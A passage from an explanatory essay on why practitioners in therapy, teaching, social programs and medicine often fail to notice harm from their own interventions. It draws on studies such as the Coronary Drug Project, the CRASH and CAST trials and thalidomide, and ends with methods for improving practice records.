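The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A client is more likely to improve if the program helps, so each success multiplies the odds of harm by 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. A client is twice as likely not to improve if the program harms, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.20, or 2. With 60 successes and 40 failures, the odds of harm rise by a factor of about 35,000, so even a practitioner who started out almost certain that her program helped would have to change her mind.

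Now suppose she blames every failure on the client. She decides he was "not ready" or "not engaged", so his case was not a fair test, and she leaves it out. Every remaining case is a success whether the program helps or harms, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Even thirty years of such records, covering thousands of people, would give her no reason to change her estimate in either direction.

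In practice she will probably grow more confident that the program does no harm, because she counts each success as support without noticing that she has decided the result in advance. If she multiplies the odds of harm by 0.75 for every success and by 1 for every failure, ten successes cut those odds to about an eighteenth of what they were, however many failures came in between.

The practitioner could still recover all the information her excuses had hidden if she wrote down each one and counted them at the end of the year. Among 100 clients, she would expect to excuse about 20 if the program helped and 40 if it harmed. But few people have a reason to count cases they have already dismissed.

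The practitioner in the running example blames clients for most of the program's failures, but not all. Of her 70 finishers, 60 improved. She dismisses eight of the other ten as unmotivated and accepts that the program failed the remaining two, so she may well think of herself as self-critical. She now counts 60 successes out of 62, or 97%, although the program lowered the improvement rate from 70% to 60%. Even if she knew that 70% of clients improve without the program, she would conclude that it helps another 27 in every hundred.

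With the same filters, a very different program would have almost the same record. Three-quarters of the clients who did not improve left early, and she blamed the client for eight in ten of the remaining failures, so only one failure in twenty counted against the program.

| Program | Clients who improve, of 100 | Failures left in the record | Success rate in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 2 | 97% |
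| No effect | 70 | 1.5 on average | 98% |
| Helpful | 80 | 1 | 99% |

The full count of 60 out of 100 would have worried a practitioner who knew the untreated rate, but the filtered record would not. Even if she allowed for the filters exactly, she would see two or more failures among 62 cases more than one time in three with a program that had no effect.

### Clients who fail for reasons of their own

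A practitioner could fairly reply that some clients really are unmotivated, and that it would be unreasonable to blame the program for them. In the example she is mostly right. Of the 40 clients who did not improve, 30 would not have improved without the program either. If the eight she excused are typical of the 40, about six would not have improved anyway, and the program held back the other two.

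She mistakenly applies this reasoning only to failures. If a client's own circumstances can explain why he failed, they can also explain why another client succeeded. In the simplest version of the example, all 60 successes would have happened without the program. A practitioner who removes the clients who were bound to fail should also remove those who were bound to succeed, and her record would then contain only the ten people the program harmed. She can't do this because she doesn't know which clients were bound to fail or succeed, but removing only the failures doesn't make her record fairer.

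A practitioner's judgment that a client is unmotivated would be informative if she made it on the first day and stuck to it. But the Scottish clinicians could hardly tell at the first appointment which of their depressed patients would improve. If clinicians can predict so little at the start, much of what they later conclude about a client probably comes from knowing how the case ended.

Teachers' labels work in a similar way. Wang and Hall report that teachers tend to blame a pupil's failure on a hard task or a temporary lapse if he has a reputation for high ability, but on his aptitude if he has a reputation for low ability. When a pupil with a reputation for low ability succeeds, they put it down to effort or luck. Teachers also tend to treat effort itself as a fixed trait, such as laziness, so they may not expect a pupil who fails for lack of effort to do any better next time. Explanations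 this flexible can leave both the label and the teaching method unchanged after almost any result.

Labelling a pupil can also help make the label true. In several of the studies, teachers who thought a pupil had failed through lack of effort criticised him more and helped him less, although a study in Costa Rica found the reverse. In Estonia, researchers followed 760 pupils and their teachers and found that pupils whose teachers blamed their failures in mathematics on low ability later got worse marks. The teachers may have judged ability accurately. But if the label contributed to the worse marks, the practitioner would see her prediction come true and trust her judgment more.

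### The patients who took their placebo

The stronger defence is that clients who take part fully do better than clients who don't. Practitioners see this constantly, and it seems to show that the program works for anyone who gives it a proper try. It would also justify leaving half-hearted clients out when judging the program, on the grounds that they never really had the treatment.

The Coronary Drug Project, a large heart trial, tested this reasoning by accident. It randomly assigned American men who had had a heart attack to a placebo or to one of several drugs meant to lower cholesterol, including clofibrate. After five years, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate and 20.9% of those on placebo had died, a difference that chance could easily explain.

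*Influence of Adherence to Treatment and Response of Cholesterol on Mortality in the Coronary Drug Project* (Coronary Drug Project Research Group, 1980) separated the men who had taken at least 80% of their capsules from those who had taken fewer.

| Deaths within five years | Took under 80% of capsules | Took 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 24.6% | 15.0% |
| Placebo | 28.2% | 15.1% |

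Among men given clofibrate, those who took it faithfully died less often than those who did not, by nearly ten in every hundred. The gap was larger on placebo, at 13 in every hundred, and the men who took placebo faithfully did just as well as those who took clofibrate faithfully. The faithful men must therefore have differed from the others in some way that had nothing to do with the drug. A doctor who saw only the clofibrate patients would naturally think that the drug had saved the lives of those who took it properly.

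The same comparison could easily hide harm. Suppose a drug killed an extra five of every hundred men who took it faithfully. Going by the placebo figures, about 20% of those men would die, against 28% of the men who mostly didn't take it. The doctor would see that patients who followed her advice did better, as usual, and she would urge the others to take more of a drug that was killing people. Clofibrate itself may have been harmful. The World Health Organization ran a trial in men who had high cholesterol but had not had a heart attack. Results reported in the same year showed that about a quarter more men had died on clofibrate than in the comparable control group.

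To compare men who were alike at the start, the research group adjusted for 40 characteristics that doctors had recorded when the men joined, including their heart condition and other risk factors. The gap on placebo shrank only from 13.1 points to 9.4. A practitioner who believes she has allowed for how ill or difficult her clients were has far less information to work with.

Murray and Hernán (2016) reanalyzed the placebo data in *Adherence Adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, using methods that the original researchers did not have. They also allowed for how the men's health changed during the trial, which cut the gap to about 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Much of the original gap seems to have arisen because men whose health was failing stopped taking their capsules, not because the inert capsules protected the men who kept taking them.

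A client labeled "not engaged" may have missed appointments or stopped doing the exercises because he is getting worse. If the program is making him worse, his poor attendance is a symptom of the harm, but the practitioner will treat it as a reason to leave him out when judging the program.

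## Harm that goes unnoticed because it is gradual, small or late

A therapist has to notice that a client is getting worse before she can blame him for it. Deterioration doesn't prove that the therapy is harmful, but it should be the easiest bad sign to notice, because she can see it without an untreated comparison group. It is often her only warning, because regression to the mean and natural recovery hide a lot of harm.

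### Decline that therapists did not write down

Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010), in *Do We Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, studied a large university counselling centre in the American Midwest. Clients filled in a symptom questionnaire, the OQ-45, before every session. Therapists often scored it only after the session, and no system warned them of a bad result. Of 4,253 clients with two or more scores, 386 (9%) started therapy in the troubled range and later scored at least 14 points worse, a change that measurement error alone rarely produces.

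The researchers picked 214 of these clients at random and kept the 70 who had seen the same therapist at both sessions and had got worse within the first ten sessions. One researcher then read the note the therapist wrote after the session with the bad score. The researchers also searched for the most obvious cases, in which a client's score worsened by at least 30 points from one session to the next, and found 41 that met the same conditions.

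| What the therapist wrote about the client's progress | 70 sessions, 14 or more points worse than the first | 41 sessions, 30 or more points worse than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 15 (21%) | 13 (32%) |
| No change | 6 (9%) | 2 (5%) |
| Better | 2 (3%) | 0 |
| The questionnaire score | 6 (9%) | 5 (12%) |
| Nothing | 41 (59%) | 25 (61%) |

The second column adds up to more than 41, so a few notes must count twice.

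Hatfield and colleagues ran the second search because they thought the first task might be unfair. A full-time therapist may see dozens of other clients between someone's first session and his fifth. A slow decline is even harder to notice. A client who gets 14 points worse over seven weeks worsens by an average of two points a week. A 14-point threshold implies that an unchanged client's score typically varies by about seven points from one occasion to another, so the weekly change is less than a third of the ordinary variation. A therapist who compares each session with the last could miss the decline each time.

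But therapists also rarely recorded the sharp drops, which they could have spotted by remembering the previous week. The difference between 21% and 32% is small enough to be due to chance, so fading memory of the first session is probably not the main reason therapists left declines out of their notes.

A therapist may notice that a client is worse but not write it down, because she is busy or because other people can read the file. Hatfield and colleagues reply that a few omissions would not change their conclusions, but 41 of the 70 notes did not mention progress. If every therapist who wrote nothing about progress, or only the score, had noticed that the client was worse, the detection rate would be 89% instead of 21%. The 23 notes in the first search in which the therapist did assess progress are better evidence. In eight of them, the therapist wrote that the client was the same or better.

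Some of those eight therapists may have been right, because some of the 386 clients had probably not deteriorated. By the usual convention for such thresholds, measurement error alone would make about one unchanged client in 40 score 14 points worse on any given later occasion, and the researchers checked several occasions for each client.

So the study is good evidence about what therapists' records contained but weak evidence about what the therapists knew. The records still matter for learning from experience, because a therapist or supervisor who read back through the files at the end of the year would find no trace of most of these declines.

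Therapists who did record a decline, or at least the score, seldom wrote that they had done much about it. Of the 21 such notes in the first search, one mentioned discussing the deterioration with the client, four mentioned changing the treatment and five mentioned a referral for medication. Hatfield and colleagues also asked 300 American psychologists how they know when a client has got worse. Of the 36 who gave usable answers, 32 mentioned worsening symptoms, which the counselling centre's questionnaire measured, but only four mentioned using a rating scale.

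### Predicting who will end therapy worse off

In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) asked 20 doctoral-level psychologists and 20 trainees to predict which of their clients would finish therapy worse than they had started. According to Michael Lambert's *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress* (2016), 7.6% of the 550 clients deteriorated, or about 40 people. The psychologists identified none of them and the trainees identified one.

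More than nine in ten clients do not get worse, so the best guess about almost any single client is that he will not. Each therapist had about 14 clients on average, about one of whom would deteriorate, and by chance alone roughly a third of therapists would have had none who did. A therapist who named only clients more likely than not to get worse might reasonably have named nobody.

However, the therapists were asked which clients were likely to be among the 8%, and Lambert reports that the experienced ones made few predictions. If each of the 40 therapists had named one client at random, they would have found about three of the people who got worse.

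By clients' third session, simple rules applied to the questionnaire scores had identified 85% of those who got worse. The comparison slightly favors the rules, since the same questionnaire made the predictions and defined the outcome. The rules also raise false alarms. Lambert writes that they marked between 18% and more than 40% of clients as likely failures, depending on the clinic. Even at 18%, only about one in three marked clients would deteriorate if the other figures stayed the same. Still, a therapist who gets three warnings and finds one real case knows more than a therapist who expects no client to deteriorate. Lambert's group has since tried giving therapists such warnings.

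### How therapists rate their own results

In *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012) asked 129 American therapists in private practice to compare themselves with peers who had similar credentials. On average they put themselves at the 80th percentile. A quarter put themselves at the 90th or higher, and nobody went below the 50th. They believed that 77% of their clients improved and 3.7% got worse, and 48% of the therapists said that none of their clients got worse.

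In *Factors related to psychotherapists' self-assessment when treating anxiety and other disorders* (2014), Parker and Waller repeated the survey with 195 British clinicians, who rated themselves lower than the Americans had. Their average rating was 65.7 on a scale where 50 meant average, and a few rated themselves below average. But their estimates of their clients' results were at least as high as the Americans'. Parker and Waller compared these estimates with published results from routine care, including those of Hansen and colleagues, Westbrook and Kirk, and Schindler and colleagues.

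| | Recovered or improved | Stayed the same | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| American therapists' estimates | 77% | 19% | 3.7% |
| British therapists' estimates | 82% | 15% | 4% |
| Measured by Hansen and colleagues | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Measured by Westbrook and Kirk | 48% | 48% | 2–3% |
| Measured by Schindler and colleagues | 73% | 25% | 2% |

Parker and Waller conclude that therapists substantially underestimate how many clients deteriorate. The table supports this only if Hansen's 8% is the right benchmark, because the other two studies measured less deterioration than the therapists estimated. The therapists are more clearly wrong about clients who don't change, many of whom they seem to count as improved. Part of this gap may come from different definitions, since a therapist can fairly call a client improved when the client's questionnaire score has changed too little to count as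 improvement.

The Americans who reported no deterioration are harder to defend. Even if only 2% of clients get worse, a therapist who has seen 100 clients has only a one in eight chance that none of them did. The other half of that sample must have estimated a rate of about 7% on average, which is close to what Hansen measured.

Neither survey measured the results of the therapists who answered it, and only about a quarter of those approached took part. Better therapists may have been more likely to reply. But this could explain the American average only if those who replied were almost exactly the best quarter, because the best 26% of any profession average the 87th percentile.

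Experience seems to raise therapists' opinions of themselves more than it raises their skill. In the British survey, therapists who had been qualified for longer rated themselves higher, with a correlation of 0.27, while Parker and Waller cite research finding that results do not improve with experience. The amount of supervision clinicians received made no difference to their ratings. Clinicians who scored low on emotional stability thought that 23% of their clients recovered, against 55% for those who scored high. The lower estimate is closer to most of the measured rates, but only seven clinicians were in the low-scoring group.

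### Harm too small for one caseload

Some harms are too small for a practitioner to notice, even if she keeps track of everyone she treats and counts every outcome correctly. For more than 30 years, doctors gave corticosteroids, a class of anti-inflammatory drug, to people with serious head injuries, hoping to prevent brain swelling. The trials conducted by 1997 were too small to settle whether this worked, but a review of them that year suggested that the drugs cut the risk of death by one or two percentage points.

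The CRASH trial aimed to check this with 20,000 patients. Doctors in 239 hospitals enrolled adults within eight hours of a head injury if they were unsure whether to use corticosteroids. Each patient was randomly assigned a 48-hour drip of the drug or a placebo. The organisers stopped after 10,008 patients, when an independent committee showed them the results so far. *Effect of intravenous corticosteroids on death within 14 days in 10008 adults* (2004) reported that 1,052 of the treated patients (21.1%) had died within two weeks, compared with 893 (17.9%) on placebo. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (2004), which coordinated the trial, announced that a routine treatment might do more harm than good.

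Consider a doctor who treats 50 such patients a year and gives all of them the drug. He should expect 10.6 deaths, where he would have had 9.0 without it. Chance alone moves the yearly number by about 2.8 either way, which is the standard deviation of a count like this:

√(50 × 0.211 × 0.789) ≈ 2.9 with the drug, and √(50 × 0.179 × 0.821) ≈ 2.7 without it

The drug's effect of 1.6 deaths is a little over half of that. In more than a third of years, he would have nine deaths or fewer, which is no more than the average for a doctor who never used the drug. A colleague who treated 50 similar patients without it would have more deaths than he did in about three years out of ten.

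Doctors would not have suspected the drug from the deaths either, since every patient who died would have had a head injury that seemed enough to explain the death. The researchers could not say why the drug raised the death rate, and The Bottom Line's *CRASH-1*, a review for intensive-care doctors, lists as a weakness that the trial did not investigate causes of death.

How many patients would the doctor need? Suppose that he wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a one in twenty chance of a false alarm when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the death rates with and without the drug, the standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

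n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.211 and p₂ = 0.179, n is about 2,400 patients in each group. At 50 patients a year, half treated and half not, he would need 96 years. As the harm shrinks, n rises steeply because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

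| Extra deaths per 100 patients (17.9 die without the drug) | Patients needed in each group | Years for one doctor with 50 patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | 3 |
| 10 | 270 | 11 |
| 3.2 (CRASH) | 2,400 | 96 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 240 |
| 1 | 23,600 | 940 |

Knowing the base rate would help the doctor only a little. If he knew that exactly 17.9% of his patients would die without the drug, he could treat everyone and compare their death rate with that figure. But he would still need about 1,170 patients, which would take 23 years, and his mix of patients would have to stay the same throughout. A slightly worse run of road accidents, or a new ambulance service that brought in people who used to die on the way, could easily shift his death rate by three points.

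Talking to colleagues would not solve this unless they pooled their counts. The average hospital in CRASH contributed about 42 patients over the whole trial, and no hospital could have detected the harm alone. It appeared only when the organisers combined the results from hundreds of hospitals.

Some doctors doubted that there was any harm to detect. A letter to the Lancet in *Possible explanations for the results of CRASH/Author's reply* (Douglas, Kasperlik-Zaluska and colleagues, 2005) objected that the organisers had stopped the trial because of its results, which tends to exaggerate them. Adding the earlier trials reduced the excess from three percentage points to two, and the letter argued that this could be largely or wholly chance. This is a reasonable case for a smaller harm but a weaker one for no harm, since by the letter's own figures chance would produce the pooled excess about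 once in a thousand times. If the true figure is two points, the harm is even more difficult for a single doctor to detect, because he would need 6,000 patients in each group.

The same arithmetic applies to counselling and teaching. The harm in the running example, ten clients in every hundred, is large by the standards of medicine, but a practitioner would need about 350 clients in each group to detect it reliably. A youth worker with a caseload of 30 might never meet that many in her career, and she has no comparison group.

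### Harm in an outcome nobody was watching

The heart drugs encainide and flecainide did much more damage per patient, yet doctors missed it even though they were watching their patients closely. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. They often cannot feel these beats, but a portable recorder will show them. People with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Both drugs suppress the beats, so doctors inferred that they would prevent deaths.

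The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that inference. The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and for 1,727 of them they found a drug that suppressed the extra beats. Only those patients entered the main trial, so everyone given a drug there had already appeared to benefit from it. They were randomly assigned to keep taking a drug or switch to a placebo. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), after an average of ten months 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

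According to the manufacturers, more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs by then. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), James Maloney, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, wrote that the results surprised the trial's own safety board and that doctors were angry to learn of them from newspapers, at the same time as their patients. He concluded that doctors should not assume that a drug works because it reduces extra beats.

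The formula gives about 360 patients in each group for a difference of this size, so a large clinic might have found it by counting deaths. But doctors were counting heartbeats, which they could see improve on a recording within days and could tie to the prescription. Suppose a doctor had 20 such patients on the drugs. Over ten months he would expect 1.5 deaths, and more than half the time he would see one or none. Without the drugs, there would still be a nearly even chance that at least one of the 20 would die. When a patient did die suddenly, the doctor would naturally blame the disease, because sudden death was the danger that had led him to prescribe the drugs.

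He also had no milder signs to alert him, because patients on the drugs in the trial died more often than patients on placebo but had no more fainting, angina, heart failure or new heart attacks. Comparing his own patients could have misled him further. The CAST researchers later found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were about 40% less likely to die of a rhythm disturbance than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who noticed this might well have concluded that suppressing the beats saved lives, much as clofibrate seemed to benefit patients who took it faithfully.

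Even with a control group, people can miss harm if they watch the wrong outcome. In an article for the James Lind Library, the Nottingham cardiologist John Hampton describes a trial in which he and his colleagues gave a related drug, lorcainide, or a placebo to 95 people who had just had heart attacks in 1980. As they had hoped, patients on lorcainide had fewer serious rhythm disturbances. But nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo.

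The difference did not particularly worry the researchers. They had designed the trial to measure heart rhythms and thought it too small to show anything about deaths. The overall death rate was about what they expected, and the causes of death had no obvious pattern. If the drug had made no difference, the probability of nine or more of the ten deaths falling in the lorcainide group would have been less than one in a hundred, so chance was a possible but weak explanation. Several journals rejected the paper, the team lost interest, and the results came out only in 1993, four years after CAST. Hampton now thinks that the drug probably did cause the extra deaths.

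Hampton had a respectable reason for treating an unexpected difference as a question for another trial, since this rule guards against false alarms. But nobody ran another trial of lorcainide, because its maker dropped the drug for commercial reasons. A practitioner does something similar when a few more pupils seem to get into trouble with the police during a program meant to improve school marks. She has no particular reason to count them, and if she does notice, she can tell herself that the program was not meant to affect crime.

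### Harm that appears after contact has ended

Many practitioners are no longer there when the harm happens. In the CRASH trial the corticosteroid drip lasted two days, but a doctor who starts a drip in an emergency department may hand the patient over within hours. *Final results of MRC CRASH, a randomised placebo-controlled trial of intravenous corticosteroid* (Edwards, Arango and colleagues, 2005) reports that, among the 97% of patients traced at six months, 25.7% of the treated group had died, against 22.3% on placebo. There were 173 more deaths in the treated group, and 159 of that excess had occurred within the first two weeks. Even that could be too late for the doctor who chose the drug to hear about it.

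Social programs can take decades to show an effect. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, the evidence of harm came 30 years after the last visit. A practitioner might see very little of a harm this slow. Suppose that each year 10% of the young people in a neighbourhood who have never been arrested are arrested for the first time. A three-month program raises that risk to 13%, and the effect lasts.

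| Time since the start | Arrested at least once without the program | Arrested at least once with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6% | 3.4% | 0.8 points |
| 1 year | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| 10 years | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| 40 years | 98.5% | 99.6% | 1.1 points |

By the time the program ends, it has caused less than one extra arrest for every 100 participants, and a researcher would need about 6,800 people in each group to detect that. After ten years she would need only about 320. After 40 years, nearly everyone in both groups would have been arrested, so the harm would again be hard to detect, although the participants would have been arrested earlier. The latest follow-up of deaths in Cambridge-Somerville had the same difficulty.

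A program can also seem harmful at first and later prove not to be, as happened with the depressed teenagers who left therapy dissatisfied. So a practitioner can't assume that a client who is struggling or in good spirits at the end of a program will stay that way.

A practitioner may occasionally hear what happened to a former client, perhaps because he writes to her or appears in the local news. But by then he may have changed schools, lost a parent or fallen in with new friends. If he has been arrested, any of these would seem a more likely cause than the 12 weeks he spent with her eight years earlier.

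## When experience does reveal harm, and how to improve the record

Practitioner experience does reveal harm when the effect is much larger or faster than regression, dropout and the other errors could produce. If a patient's throat swells shut two minutes after an injection, the doctor can conclude from that one case that the injection was dangerous.

### Effects too large to need a trial

Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, try to say how large is large enough. They treat a treatment's effect as a signal and the ordinary course of the condition as noise. Their simplest example is a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blocks the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead came out. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720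 periods of ten seconds and then moved in the one period when the mother blew. Glasziou and colleagues divide the second rate by the first, counting half a removal during the wait so as not to divide by zero:

rate ratio = (1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440

If the bead had been about to fall out anyway, the chance that it would do so in those ten seconds was 1 in 720.

One proposed rule of thumb is that doctors can accept an effect without a trial if chance would produce it less than one time in a hundred and the rate ratio is above 10. The threshold is 10 because simulations suggest that hidden differences between treated and untreated people rarely produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. The rule's proponents ask for more evidence on it.

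A slow change can also pass the test if the condition was stable enough beforehand. Suppose a port-wine stain, a red birthmark, has not changed for ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment. That is one improvement in three months, compared with fewer than one in the previous 120, and the same method gives a ratio of 80. But single cases still tend to make a treatment look better than it is, because people report their successes. In the one case series that Glasziou and colleagues found, the mother's kiss worked for 15 of 19 children.

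*A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses a recent example from cancer care, the use of the immune drug dostarlimab for one genetic type of rectal cancer. After treatment, doctors could find no cancer in any of the first 12 patients. Even if one in ten such tumours vanished without treatment, far more than doctors would expect, the chance of 12 in a row would be one in a trillion. So the drug clearly works on the tumours. But 12 cases can't show whether patients live as long as they would have with the standard radiation, chemotherapy and surgery.

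Most social and psychological programs deal with less predictable problems. Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions by how easily a doctor can predict their course, from stable ones, such as a stuck bead, to fluctuating ones, such as depression, and possible future events, such as a stroke. An arrest is also a possible future event. The researchers warn that individual cases and experience are likely to mislead for conditions like these. They mention hormone replacement therapy, which observers had thought protected women's hearts, and β-carotene, which they had thought prevented cancer. Trials contradicted both beliefs. The ratios that had misled people were only about 2, or 0.5 when framed the other way.

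The harms in earlier sections were mostly about that size or smaller. The prison visits raised offending from about 30% to 42%, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio for deaths was 1.2 in the corticosteroid trial and 2.5 in the trial of heart-rhythm drugs.

Reoffending could hardly reach a ratio of 10 in any case. If 30% of young people would offend without a program, a program that made every participant offend would have a ratio of only 3.3. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate, so a bad outcome that already happens to more than one person in ten can pass the threshold only if the harm comes quickly. With a 30% risk over six months, about 0.2% of young people would commit their first new offence on any given day. If 2% did so on the day of the prison visit, the ratio for that day would be about 10 and the staff might well notice.

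### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. In 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz and the Australian obstetrician William McBride separately linked it to severely shortened or missing limbs in newborns. McBride wrote to the Lancet that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had severe malformations, while about 1.5% of babies ordinarily had malformations. He asked whether other readers had seen the same thing. By the time his letter appeared that December, the makers had withdrawn the drug in West Germany and Britain.

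McBride's figures give a ratio of about 13, which passes the threshold even if we count malformations of every kind. The ratio for limb defects alone was far higher, because most obstetricians could expect never to see such a case, so doctors could learn that thalidomide caused these defects without a trial.

Suppose instead that a drug raised the rate of miscarriage from 15% to 20%. An obstetrician who gave it to 50 women would expect ten miscarriages, compared with seven or eight without it. Chance alone moves that number by about 2.5 either way, so she would have no reason to suspect the drug. If the drug instead caused the rare limb defect in 5% of babies, she would see two or three cases where she expected none in her whole career. The number of people harmed is the same, but she would probably notice only the limb defects.

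In the extreme case, the harm can't happen at all without the treatment. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023) argue in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* that a control group adds nothing in that case. One of them works for a company that sells wearable defibrillators and so has an interest in approval without trials, but the logic is sound. If an inmate hits a teenager during a prison visit, the visit plainly exposed the teenager to that injury. The trials found a different kind of harm. The visitors committed the same sorts of offences as the controls, but more often.

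Even thalidomide was on sale for about four years before anyone linked it to birth defects, and around 10,000 children were born with injuries. The link was hard to notice because mothers had taken the tablets months before the birth, often only a few of them, and each doctor saw few affected babies.

### The doctor who diagnosed typhoid by touch

Hogarth and colleagues explain when people can trust what they learn from experience. They call a learning environment *kind* if people get plenty of accurate feedback on the judgment they are making, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing, poor or misleading. The same job can be kind for one judgment and wicked for another. A therapist finds out within seconds whether a remark has upset a client, but she may never find out whether he would have recovered sooner without her.

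Robin Hogarth illustrated the wicked kind of learning environment with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a doctor at a New York hospital was famous for recognising typhoid fever early. He believed he could detect it by touch, so he felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease. His predictions were always right, but he was carrying the infection from mouth to mouth on his hands. Thomas judged him a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary, a cook who infected dozens of people.

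He got plenty of feedback, and it was in a sense accurate, because the patients did get typhoid, and each patient he harmed added to his reputation. The feedback was good evidence that he could predict who would fall ill, but he took it as evidence that he could see an illness that was already there. To find his mistake, he would have had to look at the patients he had not touched, or write down his predictions before he touched anyone.

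Similarly, a counsellor in a youth program who thinks a boy is heading for trouble might send him to a group for troubled boys, where the others teach him to boast about breaking rules. If the police arrest him a year later, she will think she was right about him.

Hogarth and colleagues doubt that people can correct for such problems by thinking harder. We tend to assume that the cases we have learned from match the cases we are judging, and even someone who knows that cases are missing can't easily work out how to allow for them. They recommend making the environment kinder instead. In experiments by Hogarth and Emre Soyer, volunteers who watched a chance process play out many times gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that people usually get wrong. But a kind environment is not always enough. The volunteers who judged invented medicines saw patients with and without the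 drug and still overrated it.

### The case for evidence from practice

Some psychologists think that researchers give practitioners too little credit. Arthur Bohart, an American psychotherapist, argues that a good therapist adapts to her client from moment to moment, so a trial of a fixed method does not test what she does. He also argues that she cannot tell from an average result what will help a particular client. He wants therapists to use research without being bound by it.

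Bohart has a point about averages, but a therapist can't know that her adjustment helped without knowing how the client would have done if she had carried on as before. Lilienfeld and colleagues accept that clinical experience is a good source of ideas but don't think it can test them, because the errors they list affect a therapist who adapts as much as one who follows a manual.

The British psychologist Michael Barkham argues for a more systematic kind of *practice-based evidence*. Therapists in ordinary services give all their clients the same questionnaire, and researchers combine the results from many services. The combined records include people whom a trial would turn away, and they cover far more clients than any one therapist could treat. Barkham sees this as a complement to trials. It avoids some of the errors that Lilienfeld and colleagues describe, such as relying on the therapist's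 memory of how clients were at the start. But everyone in the records has had therapy, so researchers still can't tell from them what would have happened without it.

### Repairs to the record

A practitioner can improve her record without running a full trial. Each method below addresses one blind spot but leaves others.

| Repair | Blind spot it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure clients several times before starting | Regression to the mean | Recovery that would have continued anyway |
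| Trace everyone who enrolled, and count them all | Dropout, selective follow-up and survivorship | How they would have done without the program |
| Fix the outcomes, and the excuses, in advance | One-sided attribution | Harms that nobody thought to list |
| Give regular questionnaires with alerts | Gradual decline | Why the client is declining |
| Start some people later, chosen by lot | The missing untreated comparison | Harm that appears after the waiting ends |
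| Pool records with other practitioners | Harm too small for one caseload | Errors that all the records share |

**Repeated measurement** would have exposed the harmful service in the earlier example of regression. Had the staff measured the clients again a few months after they arrived, before starting the program, the average would already have fallen to about 61.6, and the later rise to 65.6 would have looked like clients getting worse. This works only if the staff do not use the second score to choose clients again. If they admit only people who are still above the cut-off, they will again be selecting people partly because they were measured on a bad day. Several early scores are better than two because people may still be recovering from a divorce or growing out of a problem when the program begins, and the extra scores show whether such a trend is already under way.

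**Counting everyone who enrolled**, whatever they did afterwards, is what researchers call *intention to treat*. In the example of the 100 clients, it lowers the success rate from 86% of finishers to 60% of everyone. This works only if the practitioner traces the people who left. If she can't, she can still report a range. In trials, intention to treat can also make a harm look smaller. Suppose a prison visit raises offending from 30% to 42% among those who go, but a third of the invited youths stay away and offend at the usual 30%. Offending among everyone invited would be 38%, so a harm of 12 points would look like 8. Semrau and colleagues similarly complain that benefits are diluted when patients switch groups. The usual answer is that dropping the absentees, as the JOLT evaluation did, would be worse.

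**Fixing outcomes in advance** stops a practitioner from deciding what counts after she has seen the result. Before she starts, she writes down which outcome she will judge by, when she will measure it, and which clients she would not regard as a fair test. The Cambridge-Somerville staff, for example, could have named the age by which benefits should have appeared. The list should include a few harms outside the program's purpose, such as police contacts in a tutoring program or deaths in a heart-rhythm trial. A long list creates false alarms, so it is probably best to choose one main outcome and a handful of serious harms, and to use new clients to check anything else that turns up.

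**Staggered starts** come closest to a trial and are easier to justify than turning people away. Many services already have a waiting list. If a service with 100 applicants draws lots to decide which 50 start in January and which 50 start in July, it can compare the two groups in June. A city can also choose at random which schools start in which term, and a citywide fall in arrests will then affect the schools that are still waiting as well.

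A practitioner would still need many clients. If a program lowers the improvement rate from 70% to 60%, the January group will still do at least as well as the waiting group about one time in six. People on a waiting list may also put off solving their problems until July, which would make the program look better than it is. Once the July group starts, no comparison group is left, so a harm that takes years to develop will go unnoticed.

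**Pooling records** helps when each practitioner has too few clients to detect a harm. A comparison large enough to detect that harm reliably needs about 350 treated clients and 350 untreated ones, and 12 youth workers with caseloads of 30 could together supply the treated group. But pooling doesn't correct errors that every contributor makes. If practitioners with a combined 10,000 clients all counted only those who finished the program, their 86% success rate would be accurate to within a point for finishers but 26 points too high for all clients.

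After thalidomide, several countries set up national schemes for doctors to report suspected side effects, such as Britain's Yellow Card scheme in 1964. Pooling these reports works well for rare and distinctive injuries. But doctors send a report only if they suspect the drug, and few would have suspected a heart drug when a heart patient died.

### What an alert can and cannot tell a therapist

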